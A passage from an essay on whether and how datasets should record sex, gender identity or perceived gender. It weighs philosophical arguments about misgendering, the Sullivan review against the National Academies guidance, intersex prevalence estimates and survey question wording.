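Dembroff and Wodak argue by analogy with a 2015 case in which the Australian politician Mark Latham publicly referred to Catherine McGregor, a trans woman and senior military officer, as "he". They consider this wrong and give four reasons. They argue that enough of those reasons also apply to calling Haze "he" or "she" to make that wrong too. They explicitly leave open whether their wider case against gendered pronouns extends to institutional markers, such as a state's registration of gender. The last column of the table applies their four reasons to data.

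| Reason | Calling Haze "she" | Recording Haze's gender in an M/F field |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespect | Communicates that Haze identifies as a woman | Strong on a form that Haze fills in, weak in a file that Haze never sees |
| Resources | Implies that nobody need provide for nonbinary people | Strong if planners rely on the counts |
| Intelligibility | Leads others to judge Haze's conduct by norms for women | Applies if analysts use the label to explain behaviour |
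| Ideology | Reinforces the belief that everyone is a man or a woman | Stronger for a widely copied standard than for a single file |

Byrne has good replies about pronouns. The sentence "She identifies as neither female nor male" makes sense, so "she" need not imply that Haze is a woman by identity. He also imagines Julia, who uses a wheelchair and needs a different toilet from the standard women's one. Calling her "she" does not suggest that such a toilet shouldn't be built.

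These replies are less convincing for data. A speaker who calls Haze "she" can add that Haze is nonbinary, but a table with only an M/F column has no place for that information. The argument about resources is also stronger for data fields than for pronouns. Calling Julia "she" does no harm to wheelchair users, but a building survey that failed to count them could easily lead to too few accessible toilets.

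Dembroff and Wodak distinguish a duty to affirm people's gender from a duty not to deny it, and accept only the second. Calling Catherine McGregor "Catherine" or "Group Captain" does not affirm that she is a woman, but it doesn't wrong her. A dataset with no gender column would also meet the duty not to deny people's gender.

They are less happy with a single third option, because one pronoun for all nonbinary people would give men and women words of their own and lump everyone else together. They compare this to offering gay couples civil unions instead of marriage. The same objection applies to a box marked "other". Their main objection to having many pronouns is that people could not learn dozens of new ones or reliably match them to the right person. A form that lets people write in their own answer avoids both problems.

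One of their arguments counts against some of the more inclusive alternatives. They imagine Asher, a trans man whose new academic adviser calls him "she". He must either reveal that he is trans or go along with a falsehood. A compulsory question about sex recorded at birth would put him in much the same position, while a binary gender question would let him keep his history private. More detailed questions produce better data about trans people but require them to disclose more.

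Byrne quotes an interview in which Haze said of being called "him" or "her" that "it doesn't matter to me". Dembroff and Wodak hold that the duty does not depend on such preferences. That is difficult to reconcile with first-person authority, which would give great weight to what Haze says. If a nonbinary respondent is content to tick F, it is hard to see how they are wronged, although their answer still makes the count of nonbinary people too low.

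### What categories do to people

Other arguments concern classification in general. Dong and Wang summarise Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's work on residual categories, which are for people who do not fit the main ones. People in residual categories tend to go unheard. Dong and Wang also cite Dean Spade, who calls the harm that state agencies do to trans people "administrative violence", and Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who extends the idea to data systems as "data violence".

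One argument against binary labels is that institutions plan around the categories they have, so people left out of those categories are left out of the plans and must fight for things that others get automatically. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) makes this point about medical systems, legal systems and bathrooms designed without trans people in mind. Leaving a group out is unfair if designers know it exists and could easily include it.

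One objection is that every scheme leaves somebody out. A "nonbinary" box combines people who have no gender with people who have two, and Dong and Wang also criticise this kind of merging. Critics of binary labels therefore cannot demand a scheme that fits everyone, but they can require designers to compare what people lose under each scheme when it does not fit them. Binary labels do badly in this comparison because a nonbinary person who had to tick F is indistinguishable from the women in the dataset, whereas people in an "other" box can at least be counted.

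Calling an incorrect gender label "violence" doesn't help the argument against binary labels, because the same word covers physical assault. A reader could accept that mislabeling sometimes leads to assault without knowing how often it does. Anyone who calls a particular dataset's labels violence should be able to say who uses them and for what.

Categories may also change the people they describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, in which people react to how others classify them and their reactions change what the category describes. Dong and Wang mention trans people who run photographs of themselves through gender recognition software to see whether they pass, and so measure themselves against a boundary set by a developer. Dembroff and Wodak cite research finding that children who grow up speaking Hebrew, a heavily gendered language, learn their own gender earlier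 than children who speak English or Finnish. They admit that such evidence is inconclusive, and findings about everyday grammar may not apply to a column in a data file.

Looping could also be a reason against adding categories. According to Byrne, the philosopher Judith Butler has said that there was no "nonbinary" category when *Gender Trouble* came out in 1990, but that Butler now clearly belongs in it. Byrne worries that if "they" becomes the normal pronoun for people who do not conform to gender stereotypes, "she" and "woman" might come to suggest a stereotypically feminine person, and "masculine woman" might start to sound odd. He offers no data for this guess. But anyone who argues that a binary label strengthens stereotypes should consider whether a third label might do so too.

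### When nobody sees the label

Suppose a dataset records a nonbinary person as F. They never find out, so they feel no distress, and nobody uses the record in a way that harms them. Can the label still wrong them?

Woollard discusses two cases from the philosopher Gus Turyn that suggest private attitudes about a person's gender can wrong that person. Chris tells Dana that they are nonbinary. Dana privately thinks Chris is really a man, but says "they" all evening to avoid giving offence. Evan always treats Fatima, a trans woman, as a woman, but he suspends judgement about whether she is one because he demands more proof from trans people than from anyone else. Neither Dana nor Evan does anything outwardly wrong, yet Chris and Fatima would have reason to resent their attitudes. In Woollard's view, both Dana and Evan assume without justification that they can judge other people's lives better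 than those people can.

In Byrne's opposing example, Tom is a trans man who has taken testosterone for years. Two close friends who know his history privately discuss what the hormone might do to the health of someone born female, and they call him "she". They reveal no secret and do not mean to humiliate him. If "she" simply marks sex, as Byrne believes, they also say nothing false. Byrne cannot see how they have wronged Tom. Dembroff and Wodak would still object that private speech shapes public habits. That objection is about later harm, and it seems weak when the speakers are two careful friends.

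Any wrong must lie with the people who made a data file, since the file itself has no beliefs or attitudes. A data manager who changes the answer "nonbinary" to F is in a similar position to Dana, except that the manager also acts on the belief. This plausibly wrongs the respondent even if nobody notices. A designer who knows that nonbinary people will answer an identity question, but gives them only two choices, could wrong them too. A clerk who copies an outdated F in good faith has made a mistake but shown no disrespect. A medical researcher who records sex at birth to study the effects of testosterone is much more like Tom's friends.

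Giving someone a binary gender label can probably wrong them without harming them, but only in a narrow range of cases, where somebody overrides or refuses to hear an answer that was theirs to give. For most anonymised datasets, the more serious complaint is that the findings leave some people out.

### If "man" and "woman" name sexes

The strongest defence of binary labels is that they can be true. Byrne argues that "she" conveys that someone is female, whether the speaker is talking about a person or a horse. "Woman" may work like "lioness" and simply mean an adult human female. Byrne says that most philosophers who have written on the subject disagree and think that a woman can be male. But he argues that the practical question does not depend on who is right:

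- If Tom is a man, then calling him a woman is false, and there is no reason to do it.
- If Tom is not a man because "man" means an adult human male, then calling him a woman is true but adds little to saying that he is female.

Either way, the remaining question is whether people may state or record his sex. Byrne thinks they may when it is relevant. His examples are women's weightlifting, where males have an advantage in strength, and women's prisons, where he argues that males pose a particular threat to females. He points out that nobody can properly debate whether to admit trans women without mentioning their sex.

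This argument is especially strong for data. A researcher who wants to know whether the risk of assault in prison depends on prisoners' sex or on their gender identity needs a dataset that records both. Supporters and opponents of placing trans women in women's prisons would both need such a dataset to test their claims.

Dembroff and Wodak reply that accuracy is not enough to make a description permissible. They think misgendering is wrong because of its social effects, which don't depend on McGregor's chromosomes. Byrne partly agrees, saying that using "she" for Tom at work would be cruel and would invade his privacy. Both sides accept that it can be wrong to tell people something true about a trans person's sex. They disagree about cases where the fact is relevant and stays among people who have good reason to know it, and Byrne has the better argument there.

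People who think sex matters draw different practical conclusions. Byrne reports that the philosopher Kathleen Stock uses trans people's preferred pronouns by default but makes an exception for trans women who assault women. The feminist Sheila Jeffreys goes further and regards "she" as a term of respect, owed to women because they have survived subordination as a sex. For someone who shares her view, recording a trans woman as F fails to respect women. A policy of always using self-described gender therefore also requires some people to act against a moral conviction.

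Byrne's argument supports an M/F field headed "sex", but not an unexplained M/F field headed "gender". Many readers would take an F there to mean that Tom identifies or lives as a woman, and they would be misled even if Byrne is right about what "woman" means. Dembroff and Wodak dispute that everyone is exclusively male or female, citing intersex conditions, in which bodily traits do not fit the usual pattern for either sex. A designer who disagrees with them still needs a rule for recording people with these conditions.

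### People with no gender identity to report

A label based on identity can be false as well. Some people say they have no inner sense of being a man or a woman and merely answer to the word others have always used for them. If such a person ticks "woman" under "gender identity", the dataset may record an inner sense of being a woman that she doesn't have.

A reasonable reply is that, for most such people, a tick can accurately record the category they identify with, even if they have no deep feeling about it. On Woollard's reading of Bettcher, it is enough for someone to accept the gender they grew up with, without much thought. Woollard also cites a modest definition from the philosophers E. M. Hernandez and Rowan Bell, on which a person's gender identity is the category they identify with.

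The reply fails for people who cannot identify with any category. Dembroff and Wodak are inclined to think it wrong to gender anyone who does not identify with the gender in question, but they do not endorse this view because it would rule out calling a baby a boy or a girl. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has raised a similar problem about people with severe cognitive disabilities. If a carer ticks "woman" on such a person's behalf, the entry records the carer's belief about her sex or gender, regardless of the heading.

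Recording "unknown" would be more honest, but it can leave victims of sexism out of the data. If a care home records only gender identity, a resident who cannot speak is left out of any count of women who experience abuse, even if her abuser chose her because she was female. People can suffer from sexism without having a gender identity, so researchers who study sexism need to record more than identity.

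These points weaken the view that self-described identity is always the true value and everything else a poor substitute. They don't justify the two-value identity field, which can't record "none" or "unknown" either.

### Leaving gender out

If every gender label risks being wrong, a designer might prefer to leave out the gender column so that the dataset misgenders nobody. Similarly, Dong and Wang note that France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics, as part of a policy of race-blindness.

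Omitting gender from a dataset to protect people also hides sexism. Women in the United States earned 85 percent of what men earned in 2024, according to figures that Dong and Wang cite, and nobody could have calculated that without knowing the workers' genders. Dong and Wang warn that leaving gender unexamined can risk severe harm. The omission would also hide the people it was meant to protect, just as an M/F column hides nonbinary people.

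Kukla and Lance have a similar reservation about abolishing gendered language. They are open to a future without gender roles, but many people now rely on gender words to gain recognition and opportunities. Giving up those words today would sacrifice those people's wellbeing for a future that may never arrive.

These points justify collecting gender only if someone can name a use for it in advance, since the chance that it might be useful one day would justify collecting almost anything. A dataset of bus journeys for predicting delays gains nothing from an M/F column, and even a small risk to the passengers would be enough reason to leave it out. But if researchers will also use the data to study whether women avoid certain routes at night, they have a good reason to include the column.

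### How much misgendering weighs

A July 2025 US executive order on federal purchases of AI systems gave several examples of what it called ideological bias. In one, a model had told a user not to misgender someone even if doing so was necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That answer treats avoiding misgendering as a duty that no other consideration can outweigh.

Even the philosophers who argue most strongly against misgendering allow exceptions. Dembroff and Wodak object to misgendering someone even under one's breath, but they accept that the duty not to do so may give way when a paramedic needs a gendered pronoun to coordinate which patient to save. Kukla and Lance say that people's control over their social position can be overridden. All of them could consistently recommend using the wrong pronoun once if that would prevent a nuclear war.

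But we can learn very little from the example about how much misgendering matters in ordinary life. Preventing a nuclear war would outweigh almost any duty, including the duties to keep promises and tell the truth, and nobody concludes from this that promises are trivial. A reason can be serious without being absolute, in which case only something important, and not mere convenience, can outweigh it.

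Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Anyone who acts against a right infringes it, which always calls for a justification, and infringing a right without a justification violates it. If a hospital records a trans man's sex at birth over his objection because a drug's safe dose depends on it, the hospital has a justification as long as it has no better measure. A survey firm has no justification if it codes nonbinary respondents as F because its template has always had two values.

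The moral case against binary labels also depends on how hard they are to avoid. Adding an option to a new form or allowing a blank usually takes little effort, so even a modest moral reason is enough to justify doing so. Avoiding binary labels is harder for a historian working with a hospital register from 1950 that lists every patient as M or F. Most of the patients are dead and can't be asked, and discarding the column would destroy evidence about how the hospital treated women. The historian can keep the letters and head the column "sex as entered in the register", to avoid claiming anything about how the patients saw themselves.

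## Choosing between sex, gender identity, perceived gender and no label

Designing a dataset that includes gender starts with writing down the question the data must answer, then working out which attribute of a person could change the answer. A general purpose, such as finding out whether women avoid certain bus routes at night, doesn't determine which attribute to collect. If women avoid a route because strangers on it harass them, the relevant attribute is the gender those strangers perceive, not the sex on a passenger's birth record.

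The two main bodies of guidance both recommend that each question have one clearly stated target. Sullivan (2025), in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, which the UK government commissioned, recommends recording sex by default, whereas the National Academies panel puts gender first.

### Four questions and the attributes behind them

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether job interviewers favour men. The interviewers cannot see a candidate's birth record or sense of self, so any bias they have must depend on what they perceive. If they take a trans man for a man and the dataset lists him as F, an offer he got through bias towards men will count as a success for women. Using candidates' own answers would correct his label, but it would cause the same error for a trans woman whom the interviewers took for a man. The relevant attribute is therefore perceived gender.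 The best way to record it is to ask the interviewers, preferably after they have made their decisions, so that the question can't influence them. If a candidate mentions being trans, the researcher should note that too, because interviewers may react to it.

The possible causes of a pay gap involve different attributes. Pregnancy depends on the body, a manager's prejudice depends on perceived gender, and choice of career may depend on upbringing or identity. The choice of attribute has little effect on the overall figure, however. If the true gap is 15 percent and half a percent of each group is misclassified, the measured gap will be about 14.9 percent, assuming the misclassified people earn what is typical for the group they belong to.

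The choice matters much more when studying what trans or nonbinary employees earn. UK employers with at least 250 staff must report their pay gap every year, and government guidance lets them leave out anyone who identifies as neither a man nor a woman. Sullivan objects in the review's full report, *Data and statistics on sex and gender*, that nobody can then tell whether nonbinary males and nonbinary females fare differently at work. The Trans Safety Network (2025), a campaign group that opposes the review, rejects Sullivan's proposal to call the measure the "sex pay gap". It argues that much of the gap has social causes, and refers to research suggesting that trans women face a larger gap than women in general. Both arguments are reasons to record sex and gender identity separately, since an analyst would need both to make either comparison.

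A library catalogue of authors raises a different problem because it names people whom anyone can look up. A library might want a gender field to help readers find books by women, or to help staff check how many it buys. Most readers looking for women novelists would probably expect to find a trans woman among them, and listing her sex recorded at birth could reveal something she has never made public. The library also needs a rule for long-dead authors such as George Eliot, a woman called Mary Ann Evans who published under a man's name.

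Sullivan's recommendations on publishing data about individuals fit this case fairly well. Sullivan recommends that published entries be accurate and not present sex as gender identity or the reverse, and that people typically be able to keep their sex out of them. The National Academies panel adds that when someone else supplies the answer, it should reflect what is known about how the person identifies. A careful cataloguer would record only what authors have said publicly about themselves, note where they said it, and leave the other entries blank. If the library only wants a one-month display of women writers, it can choose the books without adding a field.

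Clinicians seldom need the letter itself, as with the trans man on testosterone. The Trans Safety Network cites studies by Jue and colleagues and by Nolan and Cheung. Jue and colleagues found that hormone treatment affects estimates of kidney function, which can matter for drug doses. Nolan and Cheung looked at four common blood tests and concluded that laboratories should use the reference range for a person's gender identity once that person is established on hormone therapy.

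The campaign group infers that trans patients need to be able to change the gender marker on their records. But if a trans man who has just come out and takes no hormones changed his marker, he would get the wrong reference range. The laboratory needs to know whether he takes testosterone and how long he has taken it. *Standardising Gender and Sex Data Collection in Clinical Care and Research*, a letter to the *Medical Journal of Australia* (Zwickl and Cheung, 2026), adds that hormone therapy may also alter the risk of cardiovascular disease, cancer and other conditions that differ between the sexes.

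Sullivan and the Trans Safety Network both worry about trans people who miss screening invitations. Sullivan wants health records to keep everyone's sex, while the Network wants them to list each patient's organs. The list would be more accurate, including for trans women, who usually keep their prostate even after genital surgery. But a national programme that has no such list for most patients needs another starting point, and sex recorded at birth is the best single predictor of who has a cervix.

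### One M/F variable in medical machine learning

Researchers who train software on medical records often don't ask what the M or F in those records refers to. *Sex Trouble* (Delano, 2023) summarises a review by Delano and Kendra Albert of more than two dozen medical machine-learning papers published since 2016. Nearly all of the papers treated sex and gender as a binary variable, and some called it "gender" although its values were M and F.

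Delano and Albert call this substitution of one concept for the other "slippage". They use "sex confusion" for the uncertainty about whether an "M" or "F" in a trans patient's record shows sex at birth or current identity. They use "sex obsession" for the assumption that sex at birth is what really matters, even when it has no bearing on the patient's care.

In these models, the M/F variable stands in for hormone levels, genes, diet, exercise and much else. That can work well for the average patient but badly for anyone whose traits don't go together in the usual way. Delano recommends replacing the single letter with the variables that are relevant to the outcome. This is sound advice for a new study, but a developer who works with old records may have only the letter, and removing it could make predictions worse for most patients. The developer can still find out how the hospital filled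 in the field and, if the records identify trans patients, check the model's errors on them separately.

### How sex develops

In biology, the sexes differ by the type of gamete (reproductive cell) they produce. Females produce large gametes (eggs) and males produce small ones (sperm), and humans have no third type.

A body normally develops the ability to produce eggs or sperm in a sequence of steps. An egg carries an X chromosome, and the sperm that fertilises it adds either an X or a Y. For about the first six weeks, the embryo's gonads could become either ovaries or testes. A gene on the Y chromosome, SRY, usually causes testes to develop; without it, ovaries usually form. The testes then release one hormone that stops a uterus from developing and another, testosterone, that leads to a penis and scrotum. Without these hormones, the embryo develops a uterus, vagina and vulva. At puberty,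 hormones from the gonads produce secondary traits such as breasts or a beard.

These steps are consistent with each other in the great majority of people, so a newborn's visible anatomy usually predicts the rest. The last column of the table shows how hormone treatment affects each trait in trans people.

| Trait | Usual in females | Usual in males | Effect of hormone treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
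| Chromosomes | XX | XY | None |
| Gonads | Ovaries | Testes | They remain unless a surgeon removes them |
| Gametes | Eggs | Sperm | Production may fall or stop, but never switches to the other kind |
| Hormone levels | More oestrogen | More testosterone | Large shift towards the other pattern |
| Reproductive anatomy | Uterus, vagina, vulva | Prostate, penis, scrotum | Some changes in size and tissue, but the organs remain |
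| Secondary traits | Breasts, higher voice | Beard, deeper voice | Many change, though oestrogen does not raise a voice that has already broken |

A person's chromosomes, gonads, hormones and genitals may also not match in the typical way without any medical treatment. Doctors call these conditions differences (or disorders) of sex development (DSD); many other people say "intersex". In complete androgen insensitivity, a person has XY chromosomes and testes that make testosterone, but the body's cells cannot respond to it. The baby has typical female genitals and no uterus, and the family may suspect nothing until periods fail to start. In congenital adrenal hyperplasia, the adrenal glands of a baby with XX chromosomes and ovaries make high levels of male-typical hormones, so the genitals may look partly male. This condition affects about one in 7,500 newborn girls in Switzerland, according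 to *Prevalence of Differences of Sex Development Among Pediatric Endocrine Care Centers*. Men with Klinefelter syndrome have XXY chromosomes and small testes, and women with Turner syndrome have a single X.

The National Academies panel describes the best practice for recording the sex of newborns with ambiguous genitals. Specialists and the family consider the child's anatomy, chromosomes, hormones and likely puberty, sometimes over months, and then recommend the sex that matches the gender the child is most likely to identify with. For these few children, "sex recorded at birth" is partly a forecast of gender identity. It predicts gender identity less reliably for them than for other children. In one meta-analysis that the panel cites, 15 percent of people with intersex variations had gender dysphoria, compared with at most 1.3 percent of the general population.

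### Binary or cluster

In *Data and statistics on sex and gender*, Sullivan defines sex as a binary category that classifies people by reproductive function and never changes. The National Academies panel defines it as a cluster of traits (genitals, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary characteristics) that may not all correspond to the same sex, and some of which can change.

The argument for a sex binary is that people with unusual chromosomes or genitals do not produce a third kind of gamete, so a DSD is a variation within one sex, not an additional sex. Sullivan adds that a few anomalous cases cannot make a category useless, and that describing people with a DSD as sexless or as a third sex is likely to offend them. In *“Intersex” Does not Violate the Sex Binary*, the philosopher Rehman (2023) also argues that intersex conditions do not refute the claim that every human is either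 male or female.

Defining sex by gametes is difficult because some people never produce them. Defenders of the binary can reply that sex depends on the kind of gamete a body has developed to produce, whether or not it produces any. This definition covers most cases, including children and women after menopause. But it classifies a woman with complete androgen insensitivity as male because she has testes, although she was recorded as F at birth and has probably lived as a woman all her life. A defender can accept that result, or use another trait to classify her and give up the simple definition.

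The cluster view describes her more naturally, since it allows some of her traits to be typical of males and others of females. But it gives no rule for assigning a single letter. It can also make sex sound vaguer than it is, since the traits agree in nearly everyone.

Researchers can't tell from either definition what a dataset records. Few studies examine chromosomes, and hardly any examine gametes. Sullivan treats "sex" and "sex at birth" as the same thing, but she distinguishes what a question is meant to measure from the indicators that stand in for it, such as a birth certificate. Under that distinction, the sex recorded on birth certificates is an indicator of sex, and an excellent one for comparing large groups. People on both sides of the dispute could use a column headed "sex recorded at birth" without agreeing on what sex is.

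### Why estimates run from 0.018 to 1.7 percent

Arguments about the binary often cite a figure for how many people have a DSD. Common estimates range from 0.018 to 1.7 percent, and Griffiths (2018), in *Shifting syndromes*, shows that these two figures come from different definitions. In 2000, the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling counted everyone who departed from an ideal male or female pattern in chromosomes, genitals, gonads or hormones, and arrived at 1.7 percent, which she offered as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Two years later, the psychologist Leonard Sax arrived at 0.018 percent by counting only people whose chromosomes are typical of one sex and whose anatomy is typical of the other, or whose genitals are ambiguous or mixed.

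Most of Fausto-Sterling's total consists of people with a mild form of congenital adrenal hyperplasia that appears after birth and rarely leaves doubt about a person's sex. Turner and Klinefelter syndromes make up much of the rest. Sax left all of these out. The table shows other estimates between Sax's and Fausto-Sterling's.

| Who counts | Share of births | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes and anatomy in conflict, or ambiguous genitals | 0.018% | Sax |
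| Genital anomalies | 0.022% (1 in 4,500) | Medical consensus statement of 2006 |
| Children diagnosed with any DSD in the consensus classification | 0.037% | Swiss clinics, births from 2000 to 2019 |
| Obvious differences in external genitals | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | National Academies |
| Any departure from typical chromosomes, gonads, genitals or hormones | 1.7% | Fausto-Sterling |

The Swiss figure undercounts the conditions it includes, because doctors diagnose many chromosome variations only in adulthood. Whether a single condition is included can also change an estimate greatly. Hypospadias, in which the opening of the urethra is not at the tip of the penis, affects about one boy in 200, according to *Genomic technologies and the diagnosis of 46, XY differences of sex development*. Counting every case would add about 0.25 percent of births, about fourteen times Sax's total.

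People on both sides draw conclusions that these numbers can't support. The 1.7 percent figure does not mean that doctors would struggle to classify 1.7 percent of people as male or female. Sullivan attributes the 0.018 percent figure to "conventional definitions", but the 2006 statement that introduced the term "disorders of sex development" into medicine includes Turner and Klinefelter syndromes, which Sax excluded. As Griffiths argues, every such classification involves a choice about which bodies to group together.

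A sample of 1,000 people would be expected to include no one with a DSD under the narrow definition and about 17 people under the broad one. Either number is too small to analyse in most general surveys. Sullivan and the National Academies panel both advise against adding "intersex" as a third answer to a question about sex. Sullivan would ask about these conditions only in specialist medical studies, because the question is intrusive and could identify people. The panel is more willing to ask, but in a separate question.

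### The case for recording sex by default

Sullivan's team examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and collection policies in the UK and found that "sex" no longer had a stable meaning in them. The clearest evidence is a count of about 500 surveys in the UK Data Service, a national archive. Its table combines questions that used the word "sex" with questions that used the word "gender" to ask about sex.

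| Period | Surveys | Asked for sex | Asked for gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2009 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| 2010 to 2014 | 68 | 66 | 2 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 69 | 47 | 22 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 70 | 23 | 47 |

Questions about sex and gender identity differ greatly, but most people would give the same answer to both. The choice between them therefore makes little difference when a researcher compares the average health of men and women in a big survey.

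Misclassifying a few people can distort the data much more when researchers study something that is rare in one sex. If courts convict 10,000 males and 100 females of a violent offence, and the police record ten of the males, who are trans women, as women, the apparent number of female offenders rises by 10 percent, even though those ten are only 0.1 percent of the male offenders. Sullivan also gives a real example from health care. Hilary Cass, who reviewed gender services for young people in England, found that from 2018–19 a growing number of referrals had no sex recorded, which made it impossible to study whether treatment and outcomes differed between boys and girls.

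Sullivan recommends collecting data on sex by default in all government-commissioned research, with "female" and "male" as the only answers. She says researchers who need to know about gender identity should ask a separate question. She opposes hybrid questions, which most people answer with their sex and some with their gender identity.

One of her reasons is multicollinearity, a statistical problem that occurs when two explanatory variables are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people, half of them female, includes both a sex question and a hybrid gender question, and the two answers differ for only 50 people. A regression might estimate how much each variable contributes to income while the other stays the same, but only those 50 people provide information about this. The correlation *r* between the variables is 0.99, which multiplies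 the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − *r*²), or about 50. The margin of error is therefore about seven times as wide as it would be if the variables were uncorrelated.

Sullivan is right about this, but separate questions solve only part of the problem. Even if the question were perfectly clear, whether someone identifies as a man or a woman would correlate with sex just as strongly. Using sex and *being trans* as the two variables helps, because they are almost uncorrelated. The estimate for sex then becomes precise again, but the estimate for being trans still depends on the same 50 people, so its margin of error remains about seven times as wide. Only a larger sample of trans people can narrow it.

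A question that mixes sex and gender identity does more harm when it is the only one asked, because no statistical method can recover whether a trans man who ticked a box was reporting his sex or his gender identity.

### The case for recording gender by default

The National Academies panel observes that gender affects most experiences in everyday life, including discrimination. It concludes that in many contexts, even in medical care, data on gender are more relevant than data on sex. The panel addresses its recommendation to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which asked for the report, rather than to everyone who collects data. It says NIH should collect and report gender by default, and collect "sex as a biological variable" only where sex traits are relevant, for example in screening or in research on a particular anatomical process. Studies that collect sex should also collect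 gender.

The panel still favours the two-step question, which includes sex recorded at birth, so a general survey that follows its advice will contain almost the same sex field that Sullivan wants. The panel and Sullivan disagree about what to do when there is room for only one question, or when nobody has shown a need for the second.

The panel also set out five principles for deciding such cases:

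- Inclusiveness: everyone should be able to see themselves in the answers.
- Precision: each question should name the exact thing it measures, and one concept should not stand in for another.
- Autonomy: people should describe their own identity where possible, and be free to decline.
- Parsimony: collect only data that a specific goal requires.
- Privacy: protect the answers and use them for the benefit of those who gave them.

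The principle of parsimony poses a problem for both Sullivan and the panel. Sullivan would have organisations collect sex by default, but gender identity only if they intend to use it. The panel does nearly the reverse. Applied strictly, parsimony would require a reason to collect either field, and sometimes there would be no reason to collect either.

Surveys can usually keep answers confidential, but offices that handle job applications or benefits attach them to names, often with weaker legal protection than in hospitals. Holtzman and Saperstein say that asking for sex recorded at birth can be intrusive and unnecessary in workplaces and when people apply for basic services. They suggest asking only for gender identity there, with or without a question about whether the person is trans. They also describe the US executive order of January 2025 as a political obstacle to the panel's advice,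 because it requires the federal government, including NIH, to recognise only two unchangeable sexes.

Another approach is to choose the label based on what the study is about. Norton, a health researcher whom Ross quotes in *‘Prioritisation of gender identity’ exacerbates ‘female data gap’*, would use sex for biological influences on health and gender for social ones, and would consider both together in many cases. This is a better starting point than a universal default, but "gender" is still too broad for the study of job interviewers, in which perceived gender and gender identity could give different results.

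### The Glasgow critique and the replies

The geographers Jay Todd and Felicity Callard published what their university calls the first peer-reviewed academic response to the Sullivan review. According to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026), they argue that the review would exclude trans people from research, ignores evidence that sex is socially as well as biologically produced, and does not engage with the complexity of sex development. They also say that compulsory recording of "birth sex" conflicts with academic freedom and with researchers' duty to respect participants. Callard said they could find no evidence that trans people helped design or write the review.

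The charge of exclusion is hard to reconcile with the data Sullivan would collect. Her suggested question on being trans includes trans men, trans women and nonbinary people, and together with a sex question, it would provide more information about them than a single gender question does. Sullivan would let people skip the sex question for some purposes, but not where she thinks missing data would be unsafe, as in medical records. Her default would put more pressure on researchers, who could lose the freedom to decide that their study doesn't need data on sex.

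Todd and Callard have a stronger argument about recording sex by observation. Sullivan tells researchers that an interviewer may lawfully record a person's sex by looking, as long as they note this in the dataset. Callard objects that interviewers could misclassify both trans and cisgender people. Such mistakes would be part of what the researcher wants to measure in the study of job interviewers, but they are errors in a field meant to record sex. Recording sex this way also gives participants no chance to decline to answer.

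Trans people also have reason to object to Sullivan's advice on language. She wants reports to use "women" for adult females, and says that sensitivities about individuals should not apply to groups. A report that follows this advice counts trans men as women. Analysts could avoid this without losing information by labelling the group "recorded female at birth".

Sullivan declined to comment on the critique, according to Times Higher Education's *Trans research ‘at risk’ if data collection guidance adopted* (2026). Nine days later, Anthony Finkelstein, the head of City St George's, University of London, came closest to answering it while on a panel with her. Times Higher Education's *City v-c backs Sullivan Review on gender question in research* (2026) reports his argument that sex correlates strongly with health, mortality, violence and employment, and that policy analysis is less reliable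 without it. He thought gender identity belonged in specialist surveys because it is subjective and fluid.

Finkelstein's argument supports having some variable that separates males from females. It gives less support for choosing sex as that variable, since gender identity would correlate with employment almost as strongly. The better argument for sex is that the small difference between the two variables matters in some cases, such as rare crimes. In the reported remarks, he did not answer the objections about consent and observation.

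The law has moved towards Sullivan's position in one respect. When she wrote, courts were still considering whether "sex" in the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination law, included the acquired sex of someone with a Gender Recognition Certificate. In April 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex" in the Act means biological sex, whether or not someone has a certificate. A public body that monitors equality between the sexes under the Act therefore has a strong reason to collect data on biological sex.

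The judges interpreted a statute, and did not decide what sex is in biology or which variable a study of voting or asthma should use. The Act still protects trans people separately, under gender reassignment. The court also accepted that a trans woman can claim sex discrimination if someone treats her badly because they perceive her as a woman, so an investigator may need to know about perceived gender even under this Act.

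The government had not settled its own practice by March 2026, when the health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament that her department was still assessing the recommendations alongside work on common data standards (Smyth, 2026, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*).

### A decision procedure

A designer can combine the sound parts of both bodies of guidance by working through these steps in order.

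1. Write down the question and what someone would do differently depending on the answer. If nobody can name such a use, record nothing.
2. Ask how gender or sex could affect the outcome. It might work through an organ or hormone, through other people's impressions, through the person's own identity, or through a legal rule.
3. Measure that attribute directly if this is practical and not too intrusive. Ask about the cervix or hormone treatment, or ask the interviewers what they perceived.
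4. Otherwise, choose the closest substitute and name it accurately. "Sex recorded at birth" is usually the best substitute for unmeasured anatomy, and gender identity for how a person lives.
5. If the study compares trans and cisgender people, or tries to separate the effects of sex and identity, record both in separate fields. Check first that the sample will include enough trans people to analyse.
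6. Consider who could see the answers and link them to a name. If the likely harm exceeds the value of the finding, collect less detail or drop the field.
7. Let people decline unless a missing answer would put someone in danger, and keep a blank as a blank instead of filling it in by guesswork.

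## Asking people about sex and gender, and the errors each question makes

Researchers need a question that people will understand as the researcher intended. Most reasonable wordings are good enough for comparing men with women. Counting trans people is much harder because there are so few of them. If even 2 in every 1,000 cisgender people misread the question and are counted as trans, the total can be badly inflated. Statisticians in England and Wales discovered this problem after their 2021 census.

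### The wording of the main formats

The binary question in the table comes from the UK's censuses, and the second comes from the 2019 Canadian Election Study, an online survey of voters. Holtzman and Saperstein recommend the two-step version for surveys of English-speaking adults. The last two rows give the questions on trans status from the 2021 census of England and Wales and the 2022 census of Scotland.

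| Format | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | "What is your sex?" | Female; male |
| One question with an added option | "Are you…?" | Man; woman; "Other (e.g. Trans, non-binary, two-spirit, etc.)" |
| Two-step | "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?", followed by "What is your current gender?" | Female or male, then woman, man, transgender, nonbinary or a term the person writes in |
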